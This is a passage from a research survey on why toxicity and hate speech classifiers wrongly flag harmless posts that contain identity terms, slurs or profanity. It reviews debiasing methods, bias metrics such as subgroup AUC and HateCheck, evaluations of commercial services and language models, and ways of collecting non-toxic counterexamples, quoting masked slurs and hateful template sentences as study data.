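The penalty, which applied only to listed identity terms, pushed "Muslim" down 1,855 places in the ranking of important words. "Traitor", "poisoned" and "blamed" moved into the top 20, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context of the identity terms. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also moved up, though they have no obvious connection to hatred, so some of the reliance may have shifted to other words. The top-ranked slur stayed in first place because it was not on the list.

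An attempt to reproduce the results only partly succeeded. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, found that the weaker penalty reduced wrong flags on the Gab version from 29.5% to 25.4%, but they gave no figure for the stronger one. They also tested a classifier trained on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The stronger penalty increased that classifier's wrong flags from 8.1% to 9.1%, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a fall from 7.7% to 4.6%. Results in both studies varied by several points from run to run, so the Stormfront figures are weak evidence about whether the penalty helps.

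The larger study, by Wang and colleagues, had more encouraging results for the general approach. Penalties of this type reduced several measures of bias in both BERT and newer language models, usually with little loss of accuracy. The most consistent improvement was a smaller gap in false negatives between social groups.

### From words to concepts

A classifier can also over-rely on an idea that many different words express. Researchers can test for this with concept-based analysis, which examines the network's internal representations. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) studied the concept of describing a protected group with words of disgust or anger. The researchers generated short sentences that expressed this concept, found the direction in the network's representations that separated them from random sentences,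 and measured how much a small step in that direction raised the toxicity score.

In a test on labelled sentences, all three classifiers tended to flag both "[group] are disgusting" and "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". The classifier trained on a collection called TweetEval separated the two kinds of sentence least well, and the concept scores led to a similar conclusion about which classifier relied on the concept most.

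This method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the network. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*. They trained a second network to recognise obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content, and calculated how changing each concept would affect the toxicity score.

They also traced the concepts back to words by having a language model pick out words that might explain the classifier's errors on 232 comments and sort those words into groups. The insult concept stood out in comments with words from the first group. The influence score averages absolute values, so it measures how strongly a concept affected the toxicity score but not whether the concept raised or lowered it.

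Garg and colleagues then tried to weaken the link by adding 1,000 generated toxic sentences without the suspect words to 4,000 training comments. But on a new test set, wrong flags rose from 9 to 15 out of 104 non-toxic posts, while the number of toxic posts caught stayed at 87 out of 96. Garg and colleagues report that the added sentences reduced errors overall, but their counts show an increase from 18 to 24. The increase could be due to chance, or it could have come from adding toxic examples without any new harmless uses of the suspect words.

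They ruled out adding harmless sentences with those words because they considered the words themselves toxic. Yet their test set included "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team", and the retrained classifier labelled it correctly.

### Whether the correlation is spurious

Researchers call a correlation spurious if it holds in the data but a model should not rely on it. They disagree about whether the correlation between trigger words and toxic labels is spurious.

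Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic. They therefore treat any detectable correlation between a word and a label as an artefact of how people collected or wrote the examples.

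They model this bias as selective rejection. Suppose that a word is equally common in toxic and non-toxic posts, and that collectors discard a fraction r of the non-toxic posts containing it. The toxic share of the remaining posts with the word is then 1/(2 − r). To reach Founta's 83%, r would have to be 0.79, so collectors would have to discard about four in five harmless posts containing a keyword. The equal starting frequencies are assumed, not measured on Twitter. Still, the model explains why collecting more posts in the same way doesn't remove the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

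Their statistical test compares the share of a label among examples with a given word to the share expected by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the expected share and n the number of examples with the word. If p₀ is the toxic share of the whole dataset, Founta's keywords taken together have a z of about 194. The word "gay" in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues counted has a z of roughly 40. A value of 5 would be significant even after a correction for testing tens of thousands of words. The test therefore gives a significant result for both swear words and identity terms, and it would surely give one for "idiot" too.

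That makes it a poor guide for moderation. Gardner and colleagues concede that exploiting a word like "amazing" is useful when the goal is to classify reviews accurately rather than to test understanding. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, adds that words are uncorrelated with labels only under very rare conditions. In his toy example, even "delicious" becomes uninformative only if reviewers use negation in exactly the right proportions. He concludes that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are a problem, and suggests focusing on words that could change without changing the correct label.

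Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn that idea into two probabilities. Applied to toxicity, they are:

- **Probability of necessity:** if another word that fits replaces the trigger word in a toxic post, how likely is the post to stop being toxic?
- **Probability of sufficiency:** if someone puts the trigger word into a non-toxic post that lacked it, how likely is the post to become toxic?

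Joshi and colleagues call a feature more spurious the further its sufficiency falls below 1. By that definition, both a director's name in a film review and the word "not" are spurious, but they differ in necessity. A model should ignore the director's name because it has no bearing on whether the review is positive. The model does need "not", but has to interpret it together with the rest of the sentence.

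A swear word resembles "not". Adding one to "This is awesome" does not make the sentence hostile, so its sufficiency is low. Its necessity varies from post to post. Replacing the first word of "F*ck you" with "thank" removes the insult, but "You're a f*cking idiot" is still an insult without the swear word. This assumes that the site allows profanity. If the site forbids it, a swear word is sufficient by definition, so the correlation isn't spurious.

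An identity term's sufficiency should be close to zero, but its necessity should depend on the label. As Balkır and colleagues point out, "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not, so a hate speech classifier has to consider the target. The term matters less for a general toxicity label, because "My neighbours are disgusting" is an attack even though it contains no identity term.

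Balkır and colleagues estimated necessity and sufficiency for BERT classifiers, using the classifiers' predictions in place of human labels. They started from plainly hateful sentences about women or Muslims. To estimate necessity, they replaced the identity term, sometimes along with other words, and checked whether the classifier changed its prediction. To estimate sufficiency, they kept the term and replaced other parts of the sentence with text from a model trained on neutral posts.

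| Training data and label | Identity term | Necessity | Sufficiency | Neutral or positive sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

The hate speech classifier trained on Founta treated "women" more or less correctly, as relevant but not enough to flag a post, whereas it treated "Muslims" as nearly enough by itself. A single importance score can hide this difference. SHAP, a widely used method, gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in the two abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the other 22%. Low necessity causes a different error. The abuse classifier trained on Founta also flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really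 can't stand cauliflower".

Researchers often exempt slurs when they look for words that a classifier wrongly relies on. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) leaves the words in a hate speech lexicon out of its search for artefacts in the Davidson dataset, on the grounds that they indicate toxicity. Wang and colleagues excluded posts with slurs for a similar reason. This is defensible for a word that is an insult in nearly every use, but a reclaimed slur can be relevant to whether a post is toxic without being enough to show that it is, and exempting such slurs leaves some of the most harmful false positives unexamined.

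The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. In tests on pairs of sentences, Joshi and colleagues found that erasing an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks, from a model's internal representation did little harm. Accuracy fell sharply when they erased the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which is relevant to the label. The loss of recall when Kennedy and colleagues deleted identity terms is consistent with these results.

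Balancing the labels also has limits. Models that Joshi and colleagues trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap no longer predicted the label in the training data. The two groups required different kinds of knowledge. If swearing works the same way, a swear word would no longer predict the label in balanced data, but a classifier would still need enough examples of banter, quotation and enthusiasm to learn how each differs from abuse.

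## Tests that reveal reliance on trigger words

Developers usually evaluate a classifier on a held-out test set, a random part of the labelled data left out of training. The held-out posts come from the same searches and annotators as the training posts, so trigger words predict their labels just as well. The keyword rule fitted to Founta's tweets would get about 89% of held-out tweets right, but developers could not tell from that figure that the rule flags every harmless tweet with a swear word.

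For identity terms, the harmless posts are also too rare to affect average accuracy much. Dixon and colleagues held out 31,866 Wikipedia comments for testing. If "gay" was as common in these as in their training data, about 160 comments contained it, and fewer than 70 of those were non-toxic. Wrongly flagging all of the non-toxic ones would lower a classifier's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

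Their results show that an ordinary test can reveal little about a classifier's reliance on trigger words. On the held-out comments, a classifier trained on the original data scored 0.960, where 1 is perfect, and one trained with extra harmless examples scored 0.959. On sentences written to expose reliance on identity terms, the first scored 0.952 and the second 0.960. Even 0.952 looks high, and it doesn't show which terms caused the errors.

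### Sentences with interchangeable identity terms

Dixon and colleagues wrote templates, which are sentences with a gap for an identity term. Some were harmless, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible". They filled the gaps with about 50 terms, which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Each sentence's label depends only on its template. If the classifier flags a harmless sentence with "gay" but not the same sentence with "tall", the word must be the reason.

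To summarise the errors, they chose the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on the ordinary test set. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

FPR is the false positive rate for all harmless template sentences, and FPR(t) is the rate for those containing the term t. A result of zero means that every term has the same rate. A classifier that flagged every harmless sentence would also get zero, so the measure is only useful alongside FPR.

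In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used these templates to audit five commercial moderation services in 2024. They compared 25,738 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the identity term referred to a minority or to the corresponding majority. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores on all five services. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's seemed the least biased overall. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score slightly.

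Swapping terms in 9,190 real posts from HateXplain, a collection of annotated social media posts, produced more varied differences than swapping them in templates, because the effect of a term depended on the words around it. Template results may therefore not show how large the effect is in ordinary writing.

In the largest template test so far, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) ran 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups through seven systems: Perspective, two other moderation services and four language models. For positive sentences without slurs, the average hate score was below 0.02 on most systems and about 0.1 on Perspective and Mistral's moderation service. These averages don't show what share of sentences a site would wrongly remove. The test also used Perspective's toxicity score as a hate score, which may have put Perspective at a disadvantage.

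Fasching and Lelkes included positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan in their test. Mistral's service gave these sentences scores above 0.99, and OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes discuss the high scores under false positives, but many moderators would want to remove praise for the Klan, so a positive template isn't enough to label these sentences harmless.

The same problem arises with sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was anti-Black, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, whereas OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes regard these sentences as implicit hate, so by their standard a classifier that reacts to the slur alone classifies them correctly.

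### Real comments and three versions of AUC

Tests built from real comments avoid artificial wording. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million comments from online forums, all labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, crowd workers also answered questions such as which genders or ethnicities the comment referred to. Their answers capture phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss.

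In this collection, 8% of all comments are toxic, but the share is 28% for the 10,997 comments that refer to homosexual people. A fair comparison between groups needs a measure that such differences don't distort. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, built theirs on AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one:

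AUC = P(score of a toxic comment > score of a non-toxic comment)

An AUC of 1 means the classifier puts every such pair in the right order, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it suits a tool like Perspective, whose users choose their own.

Let D⁺ and D⁻ be the toxic and non-toxic comments that do not mention a given group, called the background. Let D⁺(g) and D⁻(g) be the toxic and non-toxic comments that do mention it, called the subgroup. Each of the three measures is an AUC calculated on two of these four sets:

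- **Subgroup AUC** = AUC(D⁻(g) + D⁺(g)). A low value means that the classifier is bad at telling toxic from non-toxic comments about the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) = AUC(D⁺ + D⁻(g)). A low value means that harmless comments about the group often score higher than toxic comments about other things, so they are likely to become false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) = AUC(D⁻ + D⁺(g)). A low value means that toxic comments about the group often score lower than harmless comments about other things, so the classifier is likely to miss them.

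An invented example shows how a high overall AUC can hide a low BPSN AUC. Suppose a classifier scores 1,020 comments as follows.

| Comments | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no mention of gay people | 900 | 0.10 |
| Toxic, no mention of gay people | 80 | 0.70 |
| Toxic, no mention of gay people | 20 | 0.90 |
| Non-toxic, mention gay people | 10 | 0.80 |
| Toxic, mention gay people | 10 | 0.95 |

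The 910 non-toxic and 110 toxic comments form 100,100 pairs of one non-toxic and one toxic comment. The classifier misorders only 800 of these, the pairs that match the ten harmless comments about gay people with the 80 toxic comments scored 0.70. The overall AUC is therefore 99,300/100,100, or about 0.99. BPSN AUC uses only the 1,000 pairs that combine those ten harmless comments with the 100 toxic background comments. Only 200 of these pairs are in the right order, so BPSN AUC is 0.20. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1.

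No threshold solves the problem in this example. At 0.5, the site flags all ten harmless comments about gay people. At 0.85, it flags none of them but misses 80 of the 110 toxic comments.

Perspective's first version showed the same pattern on the template sentences. For "homosexual", Borkan and colleagues report a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The classifier could distinguish "I am homosexual" from an attack on homosexual people, but a harmless sentence containing the word scored higher than a toxic sentence with a different term more than half the time. The BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian".

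All three measures can miss a smaller upward shift in scores. For "queer", the BPSN AUC was 0.99 because harmless sentences with the word rarely outscored toxic ones. But they outscored other harmless sentences about 78% of the time. Borkan and colleagues measure this shift with the negative average equality gap, which is 0.5 minus the probability that a harmless comment without the term scores higher than a harmless comment with it. The gap was 0.28 for "queer", and 0 would mean no shift. Such a shift could still cause harmless posts to be flagged on a site with a low threshold.

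On the real comments, the AUC values were lower than on the templates and differed more between groups, so templates alone would have understated the problem. The classifier's tendency to overrate the toxicity of harmless comments was strongest for comments about Black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people, and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asian people. But real comments about different groups differ in more than the identity term. If harmless comments about Black people more often quote racists or discuss violence, their BPSN AUC will fall even if the word "Black" does not itself raise the classifier's score. Real comments therefore measure the errors that people would actually encounter, but they don't isolate the effect of the word as templates do.

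AUC also doesn't measure whether a site's threshold is sensible. In the audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements about minorities. Its AUC was 0.83, but at the threshold they used, it flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements and missed 75% of the toxic ones. Google's separate moderation service made the opposite error, flagging 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, of which half were harmless.

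### HateCheck

*HateCheck* tests many more kinds of sentence than the identity templates do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that people who quote a hateful post to criticise it "get picked up by the system". From 59 candidate abilities, the researchers chose 29 and wrote a separate test for each. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and 11 contain non-hateful contrasts, which resemble hateful sentences. For example, "I love immigrants" is the contrast to "I hate immigrants".

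Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 test cases, most of them from templates that cover seven groups, and five trained annotators checked each one. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The researchers removed the other 22, along with all cases made from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, of which 1,165 are non-hateful.

They then tested Perspective and two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Davidson dataset and the other on Founta. The two BERT classifiers performed almost equally well on ordinary held-out tweets, with average F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3. The table shows the share of cases each classifier got right in some of the non-hateful tests, and the remaining cases are false positives.

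| Non-hateful test | Example | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | "I'm the freshest n*gga in the room." | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| Neutral statements with identity terms | "I live with two [identity]." | 126 | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Positive statements with identity terms | "I love [identity]." | 189 | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
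| Quoted hate that is being denounced | "Statements like '[identity] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No [identity] deserves to die." | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Non-hateful profanity | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here." | 100 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

The classifier trained on Davidson flagged 79% of the neutral statements with identity terms and 89% of statements like "I hate [identity]". It reacted almost entirely to the identity term. The classifier trained on Founta flagged 41% of the neutral statements, a difference that did not show in the held-out scores.

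The classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. Perspective flagged 66% of the hateful uses and 72% of the reclaimed ones. The BERT classifier trained on Founta flagged 41% and 67%, and the one trained on Davidson flagged 60% of both. The two tests use different mixes of slurs, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that any of the classifiers could distinguish hateful uses from reclaimed ones.

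A classifier's results for individual slurs seem to follow its training labels. The classifier trained on Davidson got 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of "n*gga" right, while the one trained on Founta got none. In Davidson, such tweets were usually labeled "offensive", which counted as non-hateful in this experiment, while in Founta they were sometimes labeled "hateful". Each slur appears in fewer than 20 cases, though, so a few sentences can change these percentages a lot.

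Perspective passed most neutral statements containing identity terms but flagged nearly all sentences that negated or denounced hate. It seems to have flagged phrases like "[identity] are scum" without accounting for the words that reversed their meaning. A template test with only neutral statements and plain attacks would have missed these errors.

A classifier can score well on the non-hateful contrasts by flagging very little. A fourth system, the commercial product SiftNinja, got 87% of the non-hateful cases right but only 9% of the hateful ones.

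### Harmless swearing under two labels

The profanity result seems to contradict what earlier tests found about Perspective and swearing. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its staff collect 500 non-toxic and 500 toxic social media posts with profanity. Perspective gave scores above 0.9 to 87% of the toxic posts and 61% of the non-toxic ones, including "F*ck yeah!!!!!"

The studies used different Perspective scores. Röttger and colleagues used the "identity attack" score, which is for negative comments that target someone because of their identity, and counted anything above 0.5 as hateful. Surge AI used the general toxicity score. "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here" attacks nobody's identity, so even a classifier that treats every swear word as toxic should give it a low identity attack score. The 98% therefore doesn't show that Perspective can distinguish harmless swearing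 from toxic comments.

The label also explains the BERT results. Röttger and colleagues merged Davidson's "offensive" and Founta's "abusive" tweets into the non-hateful class before training. In Founta, 83% of the tweets with a slur or swear word are labelled something other than normal, but only about 8% are labelled hateful. Flagging every swear word would therefore have helped a classifier trained to find toxicity a great deal, but would have done little for one trained to find hate.

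These classifiers also caught 83%, 73% and 100% of hateful sentences with profanity, in the order of the table, so they were not simply ignoring sentences that contain it. This is somewhat reassuring for a site that wants to remove only hate speech. Surge AI's figures are more relevant to a site that filters by Perspective's toxicity score. They suggest that the score is nearly useless for separating toxic posts with profanity from harmless ones. If half of the posts with profanity were toxic, as in the sample, 41% of those scoring above 0.9 would be harmless.

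Surge AI's staff both chose and labelled the posts, and the company doesn't explain how they searched, so the 61% may not hold for harmless profanity in general. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that poor labels are a large part of the problem, because it sells better ones. But it released the posts, so others can check the labels. It also says that Jigsaw's annotation instructions exempted profanity used in a positive way. If so, many of these flags were errors by Jigsaw's own rule.

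In a more direct test, "Holy sh*t. This album is f*cking amazing!" scored 0.93, while a version without the profanity, "Holy cow. This album is amazing", scored 0.25. The clearest comparison with HateCheck would be to score its 100 profanity cases for toxicity with Perspective before the service closes.

### What short, undisputed sentences leave out

HateCheck's cases average nine words and have no surrounding context. They can't show whether a classifier correctly classifies a long comment, a reply in a conversation or a new slang term. Röttger and colleagues therefore warn that a good result only shows that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, and that developers should use HateCheck alongside real test data.

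HateCheck also deliberately leaves out disputed posts. Jokes about protected groups were an obvious candidate for a test, but the interviewees and the literature did not agree on which jokes were hateful. Leaving out such posts makes HateCheck's labels unusually reliable, but a perfect score does not show how well a classifier handles the posts that moderators argue over. Test sets drawn from social media do contain such posts, but annotators disagree about how to label them.

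HateCheck also does not show how common each error is in practice, because its 173 denouncements and 81 reclaimed slurs reflect how many sentences the researchers wrote. Hartmann and colleagues instead classified 928 false positives that the five commercial services had produced on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Neutral mentions of an identity made up 27% of the errors for Microsoft's service but only 6% for Perspective. Perspective's largest category was wrongly flagged slurs, at 23%. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of the errors on every service, and profanity for 2% to 6%.

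The coders also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful, so some of the errors were in the datasets' labels. When they chose a category, the coders could see which words had raised the score, which may have led them to blame those words more often.

For *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) tried to make the test sentences more realistic. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to write new cases for 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out those on unusual spelling. They then used another model to filter out sentences that didn't fit their test, which left 4,731 of the 5,874 candidates. The new sentences are more varied and mention prejudices about specific groups, such as the claim that immigrants are criminals.

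The added variety made the tests less precise. One example in the test for reclaimed slurs is "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. Another, in the test for abuse against unprotected groups, calls for heterosexuals to be "eradicated from society", although HateCheck's definition of hate speech covers sexual orientation. Jin and colleagues highlighted examples that did not fit their tests, and a classifier that fails on one of these may have labelled the post correctly.

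Other versions extend the method to new languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages that have little training data, including Thai and Tagalog, and reports results for a dozen current language models.

### Language models on HateCheck

Early tests gave mixed results on whether language models avoid the shortcuts in hate speech datasets when they receive only an instruction and no labelled posts from the task. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck with several definitions of hate speech and averaged the errors. Llama-3, from Meta, wrongly flagged 8% of the neutral statements with identity terms and 6% of the harmless profanity, but 71% of the reclaimed slurs and 94% of the denouncements that quoted hate. Flan-T5, an older model from Google, wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless profanity.

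Newer models do much better on HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran it on four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. Averaged over hateful and non-hateful cases, the models' accuracy was between 95% and 97%. But one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 denouncements that quoted hate. In 2020, Perspective had wrongly flagged all but 27. MiniMax's explanations described the text as quoting someone but still treated the quoted words as objectionable.

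Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap seems to come partly from HateCheck itself, which includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups. Cases with reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of the model's 13 errors on cases about Black people. When Wang and Song repeated the comparison on the 96 non-hateful templates that HateCheck uses for all seven groups, the error rate for cases about Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero.

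Swapping the identity term also exposed hateful statements that a model missed. Hy4 Preview, a third model, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but labelled the version about women "personal dislike". When the instructions included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap fell only to 6.7 points, and that drop could be due to chance.

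In 26 cases, all four models gave a different label from HateCheck's, and 24 of these were abuse such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels that sentence non-hateful because it targets no protected group. A site that moderates for toxicity would want it flagged, so counting it as a false positive would penalise a toxicity classifier for a correct decision.

High scores on HateCheck may also overstate how well language models handle real posts. The test cases have long been online, and newer models may have been trained on them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested language models and specialised moderation systems on real uses of three slurs and found that none reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned.

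## Collecting non-toxic posts that contain trigger words

Short test sentences can show that a classifier relies on trigger words, but they don't resemble most of what people post. To correct the classifier, researchers also collect real posts as counterexamples, such as a joke between friends or a complaint about a slur. They can find plenty of candidates with a word search, but deciding which are harmless is harder.

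### Why harmless posts count as adversarial

An example is adversarial if somebody chose or wrote it because a given classifier labels it wrongly. The author of a counterexample usually has no classifier in mind, but the post becomes adversarial when a researcher picks it because it breaks the rule that the classifier has learned. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the author disguises toxic text so that a classifier will let it through.

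For *COLD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) collected Chinese posts about race, gender and region and fine-tuned BERT on them. The classifier labelled 81% of the test posts correctly, but only 38% of the 668 test posts that argued against prejudice. In a typical one, the writer says that women often face discrimination at work and adds "but I don't think it's right". The first half of the sentence seems to have determined the classifier's label.

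A post that is adversarial for one classifier may not be for another. A moderation service from the Chinese company Baidu classified 83% of the same posts correctly, but only because it flagged very little, and it caught at most 28% of the attacks. It still flagged "Oh my f*cking god! This black guy is awesome!", apparently because of the swear word.

### Three meanings of "ambiguous"

Researchers use "ambiguous" in different senses for words, training examples and posts, and confusing these senses can lead to collecting the wrong posts. A word is ambiguous if it has several uses. For example, "tr*nny" is a slur for a transgender person, but car enthusiasts use it for a transmission. A training example is ambiguous if the model's confidence in the correct label varies strongly during training, which depends on the model and the rest of the data as well as on the post. A post is ambiguous,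 or disputed, if careful annotators disagree on its label.

A comment about repairing the tr*nny in a car is a good counterexample because it contains an ambiguous word but hardly anyone would dispute that the comment is harmless. It is still a good counterexample if a classifier flags it with steady confidence throughout training, even though that means it isn't an ambiguous example for the classifier. A disputed post is a risky counterexample because its label may be wrong by the standards of the people whose posts the classifier will screen.

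### From a word list to a dataset

The usual procedure has six steps, one of them optional:

1. Build a list of trigger words.
2. Search for posts that contain them.
3. Optionally, run a current classifier on the results and keep the posts that it scores as toxic.
4. Have people judge the posts in context.
5. Keep the posts that they agree are non-toxic.
6. Divide these between a training set and a test set.

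Each step biases the collection in its own way.

### Choosing the words

Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?*, kept the 1,320 of OLID's 13,240 training tweets that contained a word from an online dictionary of 349 swear words. They first removed "ho" from the list, because in these tweets it was mostly short for "how". Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, similarly removed words such as "India", whose meaning depends heavily on context, from a merged list of hate terms. Removing such words makes sense when looking for hate speech, but it makes counterexamples harder to find, because the removed words are the ones most often used harmlessly.

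Long lists of trigger words also add less variety than their length suggests. Pamungkas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which seven words made up about 90% of all swearing on Twitter. In their own data, "sh*t", "f*ck", "ass" and "f*cking" account for 64% of the harmless uses, while "wh*re" has only one harmless use and "c*nt" has none. A classifier trained on this collection would get hundreds of harmless examples of the most common swear words and almost none of the rarer ones.

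The spelling of a search term can affect how many non-toxic posts it finds. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, searched the forum site Reddit for "f*ggot", "tr*nny", "n*gger" and their plurals. Only about 20 of the roughly 13,000 comments containing the last term used it in a reclaimed sense, probably because the reclaimed form usually ends in "-a".

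Word lists also go out of date as everyday words become insults. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for such words that have kept their old meanings, such as "snowflake", "ratchet" and "curry". They merged nine existing lists into 21,263 candidates and narrowed these down to 19 words, each with its harmless and derogatory senses. If a list predates the use of "snowflake" as an insult, a search based on it won't look for weather posts that contain the word. A classifier trained on newer data may then learn to associate "snowflake" with toxicity, and the collection will have no counterexamples to correct this. But if the word alone is added to a filter list, the filter will flag weather reports that mention snowflakes.

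HALTT contains word senses, not posts, so collectors still have to find example posts and have people judge them. It is also far from complete. Franzese and colleagues had two of Google's Gemini models pick out hateful words from 522 candidates, once as an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one, and looked for words that only one role picked. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, so the researchers pooled ten runs per model, kept the 23 words that both models found and removed four by hand.

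The process recovered all five words chosen in advance as a check. But one of them, "snowflake", appeared in the instructions for the historical role as an example of an inoffensive word, so recovering it is only weak evidence that the process works.

HALTT also lacks words that changed from slurs into neutral or reclaimed terms, which a list for finding counterexamples needs too. Franzese and colleagues attribute this gap to their historical source, American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, which seldom printed slurs.

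### Finding the posts

A random sample of posts with slurs would contain few reclaimed uses or objections to the slur. Kurrek and colleagues therefore chose forums that were supportive of the targeted group, hostile to it or neutral. From 2.6 million comments they selected 40,000, written by 37,133 people in 2,704 forums. Annotators judged only 52% of the selected comments derogatory.

This method makes a comment's topic correlate with its label. The slur "tr*nny" accounts for 96% of the comments in which a slur has an unrelated meaning, largely because of forums about cars and skateboarding. Reclaimed uses are common in forums for gay men, for trans people and for fans of a drag competition. A classifier could learn to treat the word as harmless in any comment about gearboxes, which is nearly always right, but also in any comment about drag, which is less reliable. Kurrek and colleagues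 also removed the shortest quarter and the longest quarter of the comments to make annotation easier, so the collection has no very short banter.

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, searched Italian, Spanish and English posts for homophobic slurs and related terms, then narrowed the results with words such as "pride" and "rainbow". Even after this second search, annotators judged only 714 of the 4,983 posts to be reclaimed uses. The dataset also misses reclaimed uses that don't contain such words. If a developer added just the 714 posts to an existing toxicity dataset, a classifier might learn to treat "pride" and "rainbow" as signs that a post is non-toxic. Including the other posts from the same search helps prevent this, because some are insults that use the same words, such as an Italian tweet that calls gay people a "rainbow" pack.

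Collecting posts by subject makes their words a weaker clue to whether they are toxic. Deng and colleagues searched the Chinese sites Zhihu and Weibo for the names of groups and of provinces such as Henan, whose people face regional prejudice. They also took comments from discussions of these subjects regardless of the words used. In their test set, 63% of the offensive posts and 52% of the others contained a word from a list of 14,000 sensitive words.

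A post with a listed word therefore has only about 1.6 times the odds of being offensive as a post without one, compared with 52 times for Founta's tweets and Yin and Zubiaga's keywords. Part of the difference is because the Chinese list is much broader. It includes "drugs", which appears in a harmless remark about how strictly China polices them, and "rape", which appears in a complaint that people forget male victims. But Deng and colleagues also found strongly offensive words in posts that argued against prejudice.

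### Keeping one classifier's mistakes

A word search returns more posts than people can judge. Collectors can keep only those that an existing classifier scores as toxic, since these include all of its false positives.

Kurrek and colleagues scored 100 random comments from each of their four categories with Perspective, although they did not use the scores to select comments. Reclaimed slurs, and comments that discussed or objected to slurs, scored about as high as derogatory comments. A comment saying that a crush "makes me feel like a silly f*ggot all over again" scored above 0.93, and one recalling a stranger shouting a homophobic slur at the writer scored 0.889. Collecting only comments that score above 0.9 would miss the second, even though a site with a threshold of 0.8 would reject both.

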